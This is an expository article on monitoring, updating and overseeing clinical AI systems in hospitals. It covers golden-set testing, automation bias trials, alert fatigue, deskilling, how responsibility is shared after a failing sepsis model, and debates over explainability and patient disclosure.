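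A second test used scans from 2,601 people with brain tumors, some taken before surgery and some after treatment. The model outlined each tumor, and the researchers scored its overlap with an expert's outline from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The seventh version scored 0.742 on the golden set. The next five versions scored lower, and the software rejected them. But on the newest scans, performance rose from 0.89 for the seventh version to 0.93 for the eleventh. A hospital that tested updates only on recent patients would have seen this improvement and missed the decline on the golden set.

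These rejections depended on a strict rule that a new version must match the last one released. Afdideh and colleagues note that allowing a drop of slightly more than 0.019 would have reversed them. They describe all their thresholds as illustrative, and a hospital or developer would have to decide how large a drop is clinically acceptable.

Reusing the same golden set also makes it less reliable. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results begin to guide revisions. If developers test 12 equally good versions and chance moves each score by about two points, the highest-scoring version will appear about three points better than it is. If that score then becomes the standard for the next release, good updates may fail. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend basing release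 decisions on cases that were not used to select candidates, or on a fixed protocol that limits feedback from repeated tests.

### Systems that write text

When a system writes advice instead of estimating a risk, there may be no recorded outcome to compare the advice with. Clinicians can't read everything the system produces, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite tests in which such judges could hardly tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of a pediatric decision system, judges asked for a pass or fail verdict approved 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

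A judge can also change when its developer updates the underlying model, even if the product's name stays the same. A fall in scores may then come from the judge, the clinical system or a different mix of patients. A hospital can check whether the judge has changed by having it periodically rescore a fixed set of answers that clinicians have already rated, and seeing whether the scores differ from before. Clinicians still need to read a random sample of the answers that passed, since a judge can't flag errors it fails to recognize.

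### Locked or self-adapting

*Data over dialogue* describes the choice between locked and self-adapting models as "the update problem".

According to this 2025 paper, a regulator must decide whether to authorize only the version that a developer submitted or to let the model keep learning. Supporters of adaptation can point to the Toronto simulation and to the argument in *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) that never updating a model can also endanger patients. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that hospitals repeatedly validate and fine-tune models on their own data, which it says would allow a faster response to local changes but could cost more.

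The argument for locking a model is that it gives the hospital a stable baseline, so a change in performance must come from the patients, the data or the staff. If the model changes every week, analysts also have to check whether the model is the cause. Continuous learning may also be too slow in an emergency. The best Toronto settings used 60 days of data, whereas Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert within weeks.

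Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers behind AEGIS, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI-based medical devices are locked after approval and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. Lawrence Tallon, head of the UK's medical device regulator, described AI products differently in Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*, saying "they learn, they adapt, they drift". A locked model can drift, but it does not learn or adapt.

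A reasonable compromise is to keep each version locked while it is in use and replace it in tested steps. In the United States, predetermined change control plans allow this. Updates are somewhat slower, but there is time to check for forgetting and for outcomes that alerts have altered. The evidence for this approach is still indirect, since the Toronto and AEGIS results both come from stored records.

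### What monitoring costs

Checking and updating a model takes little computing time. In the ReclAIm tests, checking one model took about 20 seconds and fine-tuning it about five minutes. Establishing what was wrong with the patients takes much longer. Suppose a hospital wants 100 confirmed sepsis cases, 3% of its patients have sepsis and a nurse needs 15 minutes to review a record. Finding the cases by reading records one at a time would take about 830 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. Automated searches greatly reduce this time, but someone then has to check that they find the right patients. Afdideh and colleagues did not measure the computing, storage or staff time that AEGIS would need.

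Public records give little idea of how many hospitals do this work. Newsbeast reports that there is no complete public account of the medical AI systems in Greek hospitals or how they are monitored. It also describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's medical device database. The researchers identified 386 products with AI functions, but the database showed this for only 28 of them.

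Adverse event reports don't fill the gap in monitoring, because a hospital that noticed a gradual decline in a model's accuracy would have had no adverse event to report. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 such reports about AI devices, submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2010 and 2023.

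## What clinicians can catch when they oversee a model

Monitoring often finds a model's errors only after they have affected patients. Until then, hospitals depend on human oversight, the arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop a system. Typically, a clinician sees each output and decides whether to follow it. This protects patients only if the clinician overrides incorrect outputs and follows correct ones.

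Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. The clinician catches 40% of these errors, which leaves 60, but also wrongly overrules 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45. The total is 105 errors, or 10.5%, slightly more than the 10% the model would have made alone. In general, if m is the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the clinician catches and o the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrules,

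total error = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)o

Oversight therefore lowers the total only if c/o is greater than (1 − m)/m. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, the clinician has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one, and in the example the ratio is only eight. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. A clinician who caught 40% of that model's errors could overrule no more than about one correct output in 250 without raising the total.

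This calculation treats all errors as equal, which they rarely are. If the 40 caught errors were missed cancers and the 45 wrong overrules each led to one unnecessary scan, most people would consider the oversight worthwhile. But adding a clinician doesn't necessarily make a model safer. That depends on how often clinicians catch the model's errors and how often they overrule it when it is right, and researchers can measure both rates.

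### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. It lowers the share of errors that clinicians catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 narrative review, considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of this bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

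| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

The last column applies the formula above to the 40 mammograms. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors, and only the very experienced readers did slightly better than that. They caught nearly half of the wrong suggestions but departed from about 18% of the correct ones. Some of those departures may have been small, since choosing a neighboring category on the scale also counts as an error.

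These percentages don't carry over directly to a radiology department. The researchers simulated the AI, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Frequent errors could have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case they would catch even fewer errors in practice. But the first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have made them unusually trusting.

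In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used deliberately biased models to test whether explanations of a model's output prevent automation bias, and the explanations did not help clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below what it was without AI. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.

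### Trials with language models

Language models may worsen the problem, because they can express a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

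About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the difference between the groups understates the effect on those who consulted it. If the physicians who didn't consult the model scored equally well in both groups, the effect on those who did was about 1.4 times the measured difference.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a later trial that tested ways to make physicians more discerning. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. Physicians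 who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the cues made no difference in the three cases with correct advice, the gain in the other three was about 15 points. The trial is encouraging, but the traffic light gave physicians a second opinion from three other models as well as a reminder to pay attention. Those models may detect planted errors more easily than errors a language model makes on its own. If all three had learned the same mistake as the model giving the advice, the light would be green and the physician would have even less reason to check.

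Wrong advice sometimes sways physicians less than it appears to from the raw figures. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced suggestions that the doctor never saw.

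When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, and doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%. Doctors in the second group made the same error as the software independently, based on the same symptoms. The 17-point difference between the groups could have arisen by chance (P = 0.09). Without the second group, all of the agreement would have looked like severe automation bias.

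The assistant also helped doctors find the correct diagnosis, which was among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. However, the researchers chose unusually difficult cases and didn't let the unassisted doctors look anything up, which favors the assistant. One of the researchers works for the assistant's manufacturer, and both the assistant and the simulated patients ran on versions of GPT-4o. Real patients might describe symptoms in ways the assistant handles less well.

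There is also some evidence from real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of their patients with those of physicians who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. That seems too strong, because physicians who copied a correct assessment would often write much the same note as those who reached it themselves. The result makes wholesale copying less likely, but it doesn't show how often physicians would catch an error.

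### When a team beats its better member

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it. The trade magazine Medical Economics attributes such results partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. In the formula, it raises o, the share of correct outputs that clinicians overrule.

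The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone or the better of the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines "synergy" as a team doing better than either member, and treats it as the most demanding aim of oversight. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues when discussing synergy, and also as evidence that overseers can fail to detect or correct wrong outputs.

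Suppose that in 1,000 cases the model alone would be wrong in 100, the clinician alone in 150, and both in 60. That leaves 40 cases in which only the clinician is right and 90 in which only the model is. A clinician who always knew which of them to believe would make only 60 errors. One who settled these 130 disagreements by tossing a coin would make about 125, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the model. Synergy requires beating the model, so she has to keep her own view in more of the 40 cases where she is right than of the 90 where she is wrong. If she keeps it in 30 of the 40 and 15 of the 90, the team makes 85 errors.

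The different strengths of the clinician and the model help only if the clinician can tell which of them is right in a particular case. Fluent text or a bare risk score does little to help her judge this. She has a much better basis for disagreeing when she has information that the model lacks, such as what the patient looks like or what the family has just told her. However vigilant she is, she cannot catch the errors that she and the model share, and this overlap was considerable in the Spanish simulation.

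Services can get around this difficulty by giving clinicians a narrower task than correcting the model. In the live breast screening system described earlier, readers gave some mammograms an additional review because the AI had flagged them. The service did not depend on readers noticing that a confident prediction was wrong, and a mistaken flag usually led only to a quick second look. Deferring uncertain cases to clinicians also divides the work in advance, but the cases left to the model then get less human attention.

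### Alert fatigue and time pressure

Alert fatigue is clinicians' tendency to respond less to alerts when they receive many, most of them false. In the emergency call example at the start, lowering the threshold caught 47 of the 50 seriously ill callers instead of 40, but raised the number of alerts from 135 to 332. If staff act properly on 90% of alerts at the higher threshold but only 70% at the lower one, they help 36 seriously ill callers before the change and 33 after it. A test of the software alone would show the model's better sensitivity but miss that the service helps fewer seriously ill callers.

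Clinicians can have a sensible reason to ignore alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues scored individual predictions from Epic's sepsis model, they found 24 false alerts for each correct one, so a nurse who had learned this would be right to expect the next alert to be false. But sepsis can kill, so even a 4% chance may justify a quick look at the patient. The danger is that nurses stop looking, or start ignoring a different alert that is usually correct.

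Each check also takes time. At the threshold of 9 tested at Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model would produce about 211 alerts per 1,000 encounters. If each took ten minutes to assess, staff would spend 35 hours on them, including 31 on false alarms. The AI assistant in the Spanish simulation lengthened consultations by 10.7%, which would add nearly 40 minutes to six hours of consultations. A doctor short of time will probably cut back on checking first, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than testing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward rapid acceptance.

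A very accurate model is also difficult to oversee because its errors are rare. If it is wrong once in 100 scans and a radiologist reads 50 scans a day, she encounters one error every two days on average. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. She also gets little practice in recognizing the model's errors. Unless somebody later tells her which ones she missed, she may come to believe that the model made none.

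### Loss of skill

Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, threatens oversight because a clinician who can no longer make a diagnosis unaided is less likely to notice a wrong one. In the opening example, if the share of errors caught fell from 40% to 25%, the total error would rise from 10.5% to 12% without any change in the model. Deskilling also makes outages more dangerous, because the fallback is usually the same clinicians working without the software.

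Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of proficiency in colonoscopy, where AI can point out growths that the doctor might overlook. Medical Economics describes this loss as already documented among endoscopists exposed to such AI. Comparing how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in unassisted colonoscopies before and after a clinic introduces AI can show a decline even if nobody has lost any skill.

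Suppose a clinic has 400 patients at raised risk, 45% of whom have an adenoma, and 600 at ordinary risk, 20% of whom have one. Doctors who find every adenoma will have a detection rate of 30%. The clinic then introduces AI and uses it for 300 of the raised-risk patients and 200 of the others. Only 25% of the 500 patients still examined without AI have an adenoma, so the detection rate in unassisted colonoscopies falls by five percentage points because the mix of patients has changed. A heavier workload or a change of staff in the same months could also lower the rate.

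A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine comparable patients unaided. Testing should continue after the AI is withdrawn, to measure how quickly any lost skill returns. Trainees need a separate test because those who have always worked with the software may never acquire the skill, and they would have no earlier unaided performance for comparison.

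*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. A hospital could, for example, schedule regular sessions without AI, or have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the model's. The second measure also helps against automation bias, since it's harder to defer to the model after writing down a different answer. Both measures take time, and unassisted sessions deprive some patients of any benefit the AI offers. Deskilling is a plausible risk and deserves monitoring, but the case for accepting these drawbacks would be stronger if researchers had shown how much skill clinicians lose and how much practice prevents the loss.

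### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that effective human oversight requires access to the relevant information, the power to intervene, enough self-control to act on one's own judgment, and intentions that fit the role. The last two conditions are easy to overlook. An exhausted doctor may know that an output is wrong and still let it pass. A manager who mainly wants the software to look successful may know about an error and be able to stop it, but not want to.

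Building on this work, Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organization must assign to particular people and train them to do. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so naming an overseer isn't enough if that person catches nothing. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

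One framework for overseeing a model divides the task into monitoring and intervention. To monitor the model, the overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. The framework helps find where oversight breaks down. It came out of a seminar, and its supporters have so far tried it on written cases from four fields, including medical diagnosis, so it is not yet known whether hospitals that use it catch more errors.

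### A sepsis alert on the night shift

At three in the morning, a nurse with eight patients gets a sepsis alert for a man who had bowel surgery two days ago. The screen shows his score, which is just above the threshold. It does not show that the score rose because of his pulse, or that his last blood count is 18 hours old. She would have to open three other screens to find this information.

A clinician who has already dismissed five alerts since midnight might easily overlook the next one. If she does look, she has to interpret it. A fast pulse after surgery can come from pain, blood loss or infection. If she has time to go to the bedside, she can distinguish these much better there than from the model's score, which gives her an advantage over the model.

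Suppose a nurse responding to an alert suspects sepsis. She can't prescribe antibiotics, and the doctor she has to call is covering three wards and busy with an emergency. She has the authority to call, but she can't get treatment started for the next hour. If she thinks the alert is false, she can dismiss it with one click. She is in the ninth hour of her shift, and the hospital measures how quickly nurses close alerts. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, her self-control is under strain, and the hospital has given her the unfitting intention of clearing the screen.

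Most of the remedies are outside the nurse's control. The hospital could display the inputs behind the score and how old each one is, let her call the rapid response team directly, and measure whether septic patients receive timely treatment instead of how fast staff clear alerts. It could also raise the threshold at night, when fewer people are available to respond. The remaining alerts would get better attention, but more cases would be missed.

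When a system only issues alerts, a nurse can reject a false one, but she has no alert to review when the model misses a case. If a patient with a low score is developing sepsis, she will notice only if she still does her ordinary rounds and doesn't take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Human oversight of such a system therefore protects patients mainly against false alarms, unless the hospital keeps some way of detecting illness that does not depend on the model.

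A second overseer helps less than one might expect. If a nurse and a doctor each caught 40% of the model's errors independently, together they would catch 64%. But the doctor may assume the nurse has examined the patient, while the nurse assumes the doctor will check the results. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found the same kind of risk, with responsibility spread across two official overseers.

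### Oversight of the system over time

The nurse can judge one alert, but she can't tell from it whether the model is getting worse. Gaube and colleagues call her task real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which people examine many cases over days or weeks. They may then retrain the model, redesign it or change how staff use it. Gaube and colleagues also describe a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. In their example, a radiologist corrects a single report, a safety officer looks for patterns in such corrections, and a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected type of scan and notify the vendor.

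Either kind of oversight can fail while the other works. A nurse who dismisses two false alerts per shift about patients recovering from bowel surgery has handled both correctly, as have her colleagues on other wards. But only someone who counts dismissals across the hospital will notice that bowel surgery causes a large share of its false alerts. Conversely, a monthly report can show that the model is accurate on average without helping the man with the 18-hour-old blood count.

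Clinicians' corrections can serve as feedback on a model. According to Pulse+IT, an Australian digital health publication, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia called the "clinician override feedback loop" one of the most valuable safeguards in a national virtual care service that used AI for triage. Overrides are easy to collect and are available long before final diagnoses.

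Overrides are also a biased record of the model's errors. In the opening example, the clinician overrode 85 outputs per 1,000, but only 40 of these were wrong. The other 45 were correct, and the 60 errors that the clinician accepted do not appear in the override log. If developers retrained the model to agree with every override, they would teach it more mistakes than corrections. The hospital needs to check overrides against patient outcomes and have somebody review a random sample of accepted outputs.

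It is unclear how many hospitals keep clinicians overseeing a model after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This doesn't establish the article's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", because a hospital may have had a committee or reporting channel that the study didn't mention. The article also doesn't name the review's authors or journal, which makes the finding hard to check. The 12 studies are weak evidence about what hospitals do, but they suggest that researchers rarely consider continuing oversight worth describing.

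*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, recommends that future studies measure alert fatigue, over-reliance and deskilling alongside a model's performance.

A hospital could start by measuring the two rates in the opening formula, giving clinicians simulated cases, some with wrong outputs, and recording how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they overrule. With 50 wrong outputs and a catch rate of 40%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, enough to distinguish a ward that catches most errors from one that catches few. Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than they would be on a night shift, so the measured catch rate is best read as an upper limit.

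## Who owes what to the patient

A hospital may know how many of a model's errors its clinicians catch, but it still has to decide who should have prevented the rest. Medical ethics often starts from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) applied them to clinical decision systems in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Each principle implies a duty toward patients, but none specifies who has to carry it out.

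### Four principles and the duties they imply

Beneficence means doing as much good for patients as possible, which implies a duty to use tools that help them. A hospital can't fulfill this duty just by buying the model with the highest AUROC, because ranking patients accurately by risk may not improve anyone's health. It can also breach the duty by leaving a useful tool unused.

Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm patients, including through what Amann and colleagues call "excessive or inappropriate use of medical means". A model can become harmful without anyone at the bedside noticing, so to fulfill this duty hospitals need someone to test the model on the patients it will serve and keep monitoring it.

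Autonomy is the patient's right to decide on their own care. Patients need the relevant information to exercise this right, so autonomy implies a duty to disclose. Justice requires equal access to the benefits of medical progress, without unjustified discrimination. This implies a duty not to leave some patients with a tool that nobody has tested on people like them.

These duties can conflict. If a sepsis alert has worked well elsewhere but nobody has tested it on children, beneficence favors using it on a children's ward now, and non-maleficence favors waiting. Neither principle always outranks the other, so the hospital has to estimate how much good or harm each choice would do.

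### Who can know, and who can prevent

One way to allocate the duties is to ask who can know of a failure and who can prevent it. These questions follow the two conditions that many philosophers set for moral responsibility, that a person controlled the action and that they understood it and its probable consequences well enough. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) traces these conditions back to Aristotle. Lacking either is an excuse, unless the person lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence. A hospital therefore can't use ignorance of a failure as an excuse if it never checked its results.

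Suppose a developer has sold a sepsis model to 40 hospitals. One of them replaces its laboratory software, and lactate results stop reaching the model, which treats every missing result as normal. Many patients' predicted risks fall to half their correct values, so a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a score of 10% and triggers no alert.

A nurse could hardly discover this from her own patients. If ten of them each have a score of 10%, she should expect one case of sepsis, but on average there will be two. Even with a correct model, though, two or more of the ten would develop sepsis about 26% of the time. The hospital can look at 1,000 such patients. It would expect 100 cases and find about 200, far more than chance could explain.

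| | Can know | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software handles missing results, and on whom it was tested | Make the software warn of missing results, and correct it at all 40 hospitals |
| Hospital | Whether predicted and observed cases agree | Test the model after changing other software, or switch it off |
| Clinician | Whether a patient looks sicker than the score suggests | Examine and treat the patient, and report the mismatch |
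| Regulator | Whether several hospitals report the same fault | Require reports, warn other hospitals, or restrict the product |

In this case, the hospital bears much of the responsibility because it changed the laboratory software without checking the model. The developer shares that responsibility because missing results are easy to foresee, and treating them as normal hides the problem. The clinician owes the patient a proper examination whatever the model's score, but could not have been expected to notice that the model was no longer calibrated.

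Sometimes one party knows of a failure but only another can correct it. A hospital may find that a model's risk estimates are too low but have no access to its parameters. The hospital should then tell the developer, who has to repair the model. If waiting for the repair would be dangerous, the hospital should also switch off the alert.

The test assigns tasks but not percentages of blame. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* mentions "collective responsibility" as a way to keep liability from becoming diffuse. This approach could leave each party waiting for the others unless they agree on their tasks in advance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, finds that studies of hospital AI often leave responsibility unsettled. In one study, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, but it was unclear who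 was responsible for 12 missed cases.

### Clinicians who answer for outputs they cannot check

If a patient with a falsely low score dies, an investigation may blame the nearest clinician. The record will show which doctor saw the patient and when she ordered antibiotics, but perhaps not that the lactate results were missing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for an automated system's behavior when they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography.

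Elish developed the concept from several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. Such cases can show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how often in hospitals.

Habli and colleagues examine the problem using the AI Clinician, an experimental system for sepsis treatment from Imperial College London. It uses 48 features from a patient's record to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour period. When they wrote, researchers had tested it only on past records. Some fluid losses never enter the record, so the system could recommend more fluid even when a clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged. It also doesn't use the patient's earlier states, so it could suggest sudden changes in drug doses that go against usual practice.

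The clinician makes the final decision, and Habli and colleagues accept that she meets both conditions of responsibility for it. But she has no control over how the software interprets the data and may not be able to find out why it recommends a dose. If she works out the treatment herself, the system adds little, and if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and understanding.

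Habli and colleagues conclude that developers and safety engineers should share moral accountability, although nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for it. They also want safety assurance to continue after a system enters use. Developers of safety-critical systems often write a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. In the sepsis example, the safety case would have relied on the assumption that lactate results reach the model. New laboratory software would undermine that assumption, so somebody would have to revise the case.

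One reply is that professional responsibility already covers imperfect tools. Doctors are answerable for how they use drugs whose mechanisms they don't fully understand and laboratory machines they can't inspect. In the interviews reported in *Expectation management in AI*, physicians thought that accountability for AI errors should rest with them, while most groups expected the company to be accountable, alone or with the user.

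A doctor can reasonably trust a laboratory result because the manufacturer states how accurate the test is and laboratory staff regularly run control samples. If they fail to do this and a result is wrong, few people would blame the doctor who relied on it. By the same reasoning, a clinician is responsible for ignoring obvious signs of illness, but not for trusting a risk score that the hospital should have checked.

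Leaving it unclear who owes what to the patient can discourage clinicians from using helpful tools. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, nearly all participants thought that the lack of clear rules made clinicians less willing to rely on AI. A consultant psychiatrist compared making decisions with AI to "standing on sand".

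### The dispute over explanation

Amann and colleagues argue that clinical decision systems should be explainable, meaning that a person can reconstruct why the system made a prediction. They distinguish general explanations of how a system reaches its conclusions from explanations of a single prediction. Laboratory tests offer only the general kind, since we know the chemistry behind them but can't explain an individual result. AI systems can often offer both, and Amann and colleagues think high-risk uses will regularly need explanations of single predictions.

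Amann and colleagues derive the requirement for explainability from all four principles of biomedical ethics. Patients need to know which goals and factors shape a recommendation to judge whether it fits their own values. The AI Clinician, for example, was designed to prevent deaths, but some patients care more about reducing their suffering. Physicians who understand an output can adapt it to the patient and catch some misclassifications. Explanations can also help developers detect bias, though Amann and colleagues acknowledge that they reveal systematic errors more readily than random ones.

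The philosopher Alex John London doubts that medicine should demand so much. In 2019, he noted that doctors had prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and argued that plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing gives better grounds for trust than an explanation does. A rule that favored simpler but less accurate models could harm patients.

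Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that a hospital can demand both testing and explanation. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading, because medicine requires users of some complex tools, such as X-ray machines, to understand how they work and how they can fail. London's point about accuracy still matters if a hospital has to choose between a more accurate opaque model and a less accurate explainable one. Suppose the opaque model misses 10 of 100 sick patients and the explainable one misses 15. If clinicians catch a fifth of the opaque model's misses and half of the explainable model's, 8 patients remain undetected with the opaque model and 7.5 with the explainable one. The explainable model is slightly better, but only because the example assumes that clinicians catch a much larger share of its misses.

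That assumption is open to doubt, since explanations did not prevent automation bias in the experiments described earlier. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behavior, but argue that they are not useful for individual decisions. As Cinà and colleagues summarize their argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition. For example, a heat map might highlight the kidney on a scan without showing whether the model responded to the kidney or to something irrelevant in the same place.

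Cinà and colleagues reply that this mainly applies to images. In health records, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a patient's glucose to have raised the score. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. But Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can be persuasive without being much evidence that the prediction is dependable.

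Data shift shows the strengths and limits of each position. In the sepsis example, an explanation that listed "lactate: normal" would reveal the fault to any doctor who knew that the patient's lactate was high. This supports Amann and colleagues. But explanations can look equally sensible when the risks are wrong. Consider again the new drug that halves every patient's odds of a heart attack. A simple model might calculate a patient's log odds as

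baseline + troponin + age = −2.20 + 0.90 + 0.45 = −0.85

This corresponds to a risk of 30%. With the drug, the correct baseline is −2.89 and the risk is about 18%. The contributions of troponin and age stay the same, so an explanation that lists them would give the doctor no reason to doubt the 30%.

London argues that a model's accuracy counts only for the tasks and conditions in which someone has tested it. He wants developers to state a model's approved uses, much as drug developers do, and to find out where it stops being accurate. He also wants hospitals to keep auditing it. Comparing observed and expected heart attacks would expose the wrong baseline, but only after the hospital had seen enough patients, and London's approach gives the doctor at the bedside no warning before then.

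In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to catch a system's flaws and biases, which suggests using them in the audit. If lactate had raised the scores of hundreds of patients each month and suddenly raised none, an analyst would see from the explanations that something had changed, even if no single one looked odd.

Explanations are therefore most justified when inputs have a plain meaning and clinicians can check them at the bedside. A hospital owes its clinicians at least a view of those inputs, which would have exposed the missing lactate and can be provided with little loss of accuracy. It can't substitute an explanation for monitoring, because a list of inputs doesn't reliably show that the predicted risks are calibrated.

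### What patients should be told

Amann and colleagues found no ethical consensus in 2020 on whether consent requires telling patients about an opaque AI system. They argue that hiding it could undermine autonomy and damage trust, especially if a patient later asks for an explanation that the doctor can't give. But hospitals don't ask patients to consent to every laboratory machine, and most patients would learn little from a long list of software.

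A reasonable test for whether to tell patients about an AI system's role in their care is whether knowing could change what they decide. A sepsis alert prompts a nurse to check on someone, which few patients would refuse, so a general notice may be enough. If a model's prediction is a main reason for advising against surgery, the doctor should tell the patient, who might want a second opinion. If the patient is unconscious, the doctor may need to tell a relative or other representative.

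Surveys of patients' attitudes to AI give mixed results. In *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026) describe one in which US adults were less likely to trust or seek care from a physician who advertised using AI. In another, 82% of 418 people with diabetes were willing to use wearable devices with AI if their healthcare providers recommended them. Shao and colleagues also write that some surveys found greater trust in physicians who use AI, but they later cite the same source for the negative result.

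These surveys measure trust and willingness, not whether patients want to be informed. A patient who distrusts AI may have an especially strong interest in knowing about its use. The finding about advertising suggests that physicians could lose some patients by disclosing their use of AI, and so have a reason to stay silent. This is an argument for making disclosure hospital policy instead of leaving it to each doctor.

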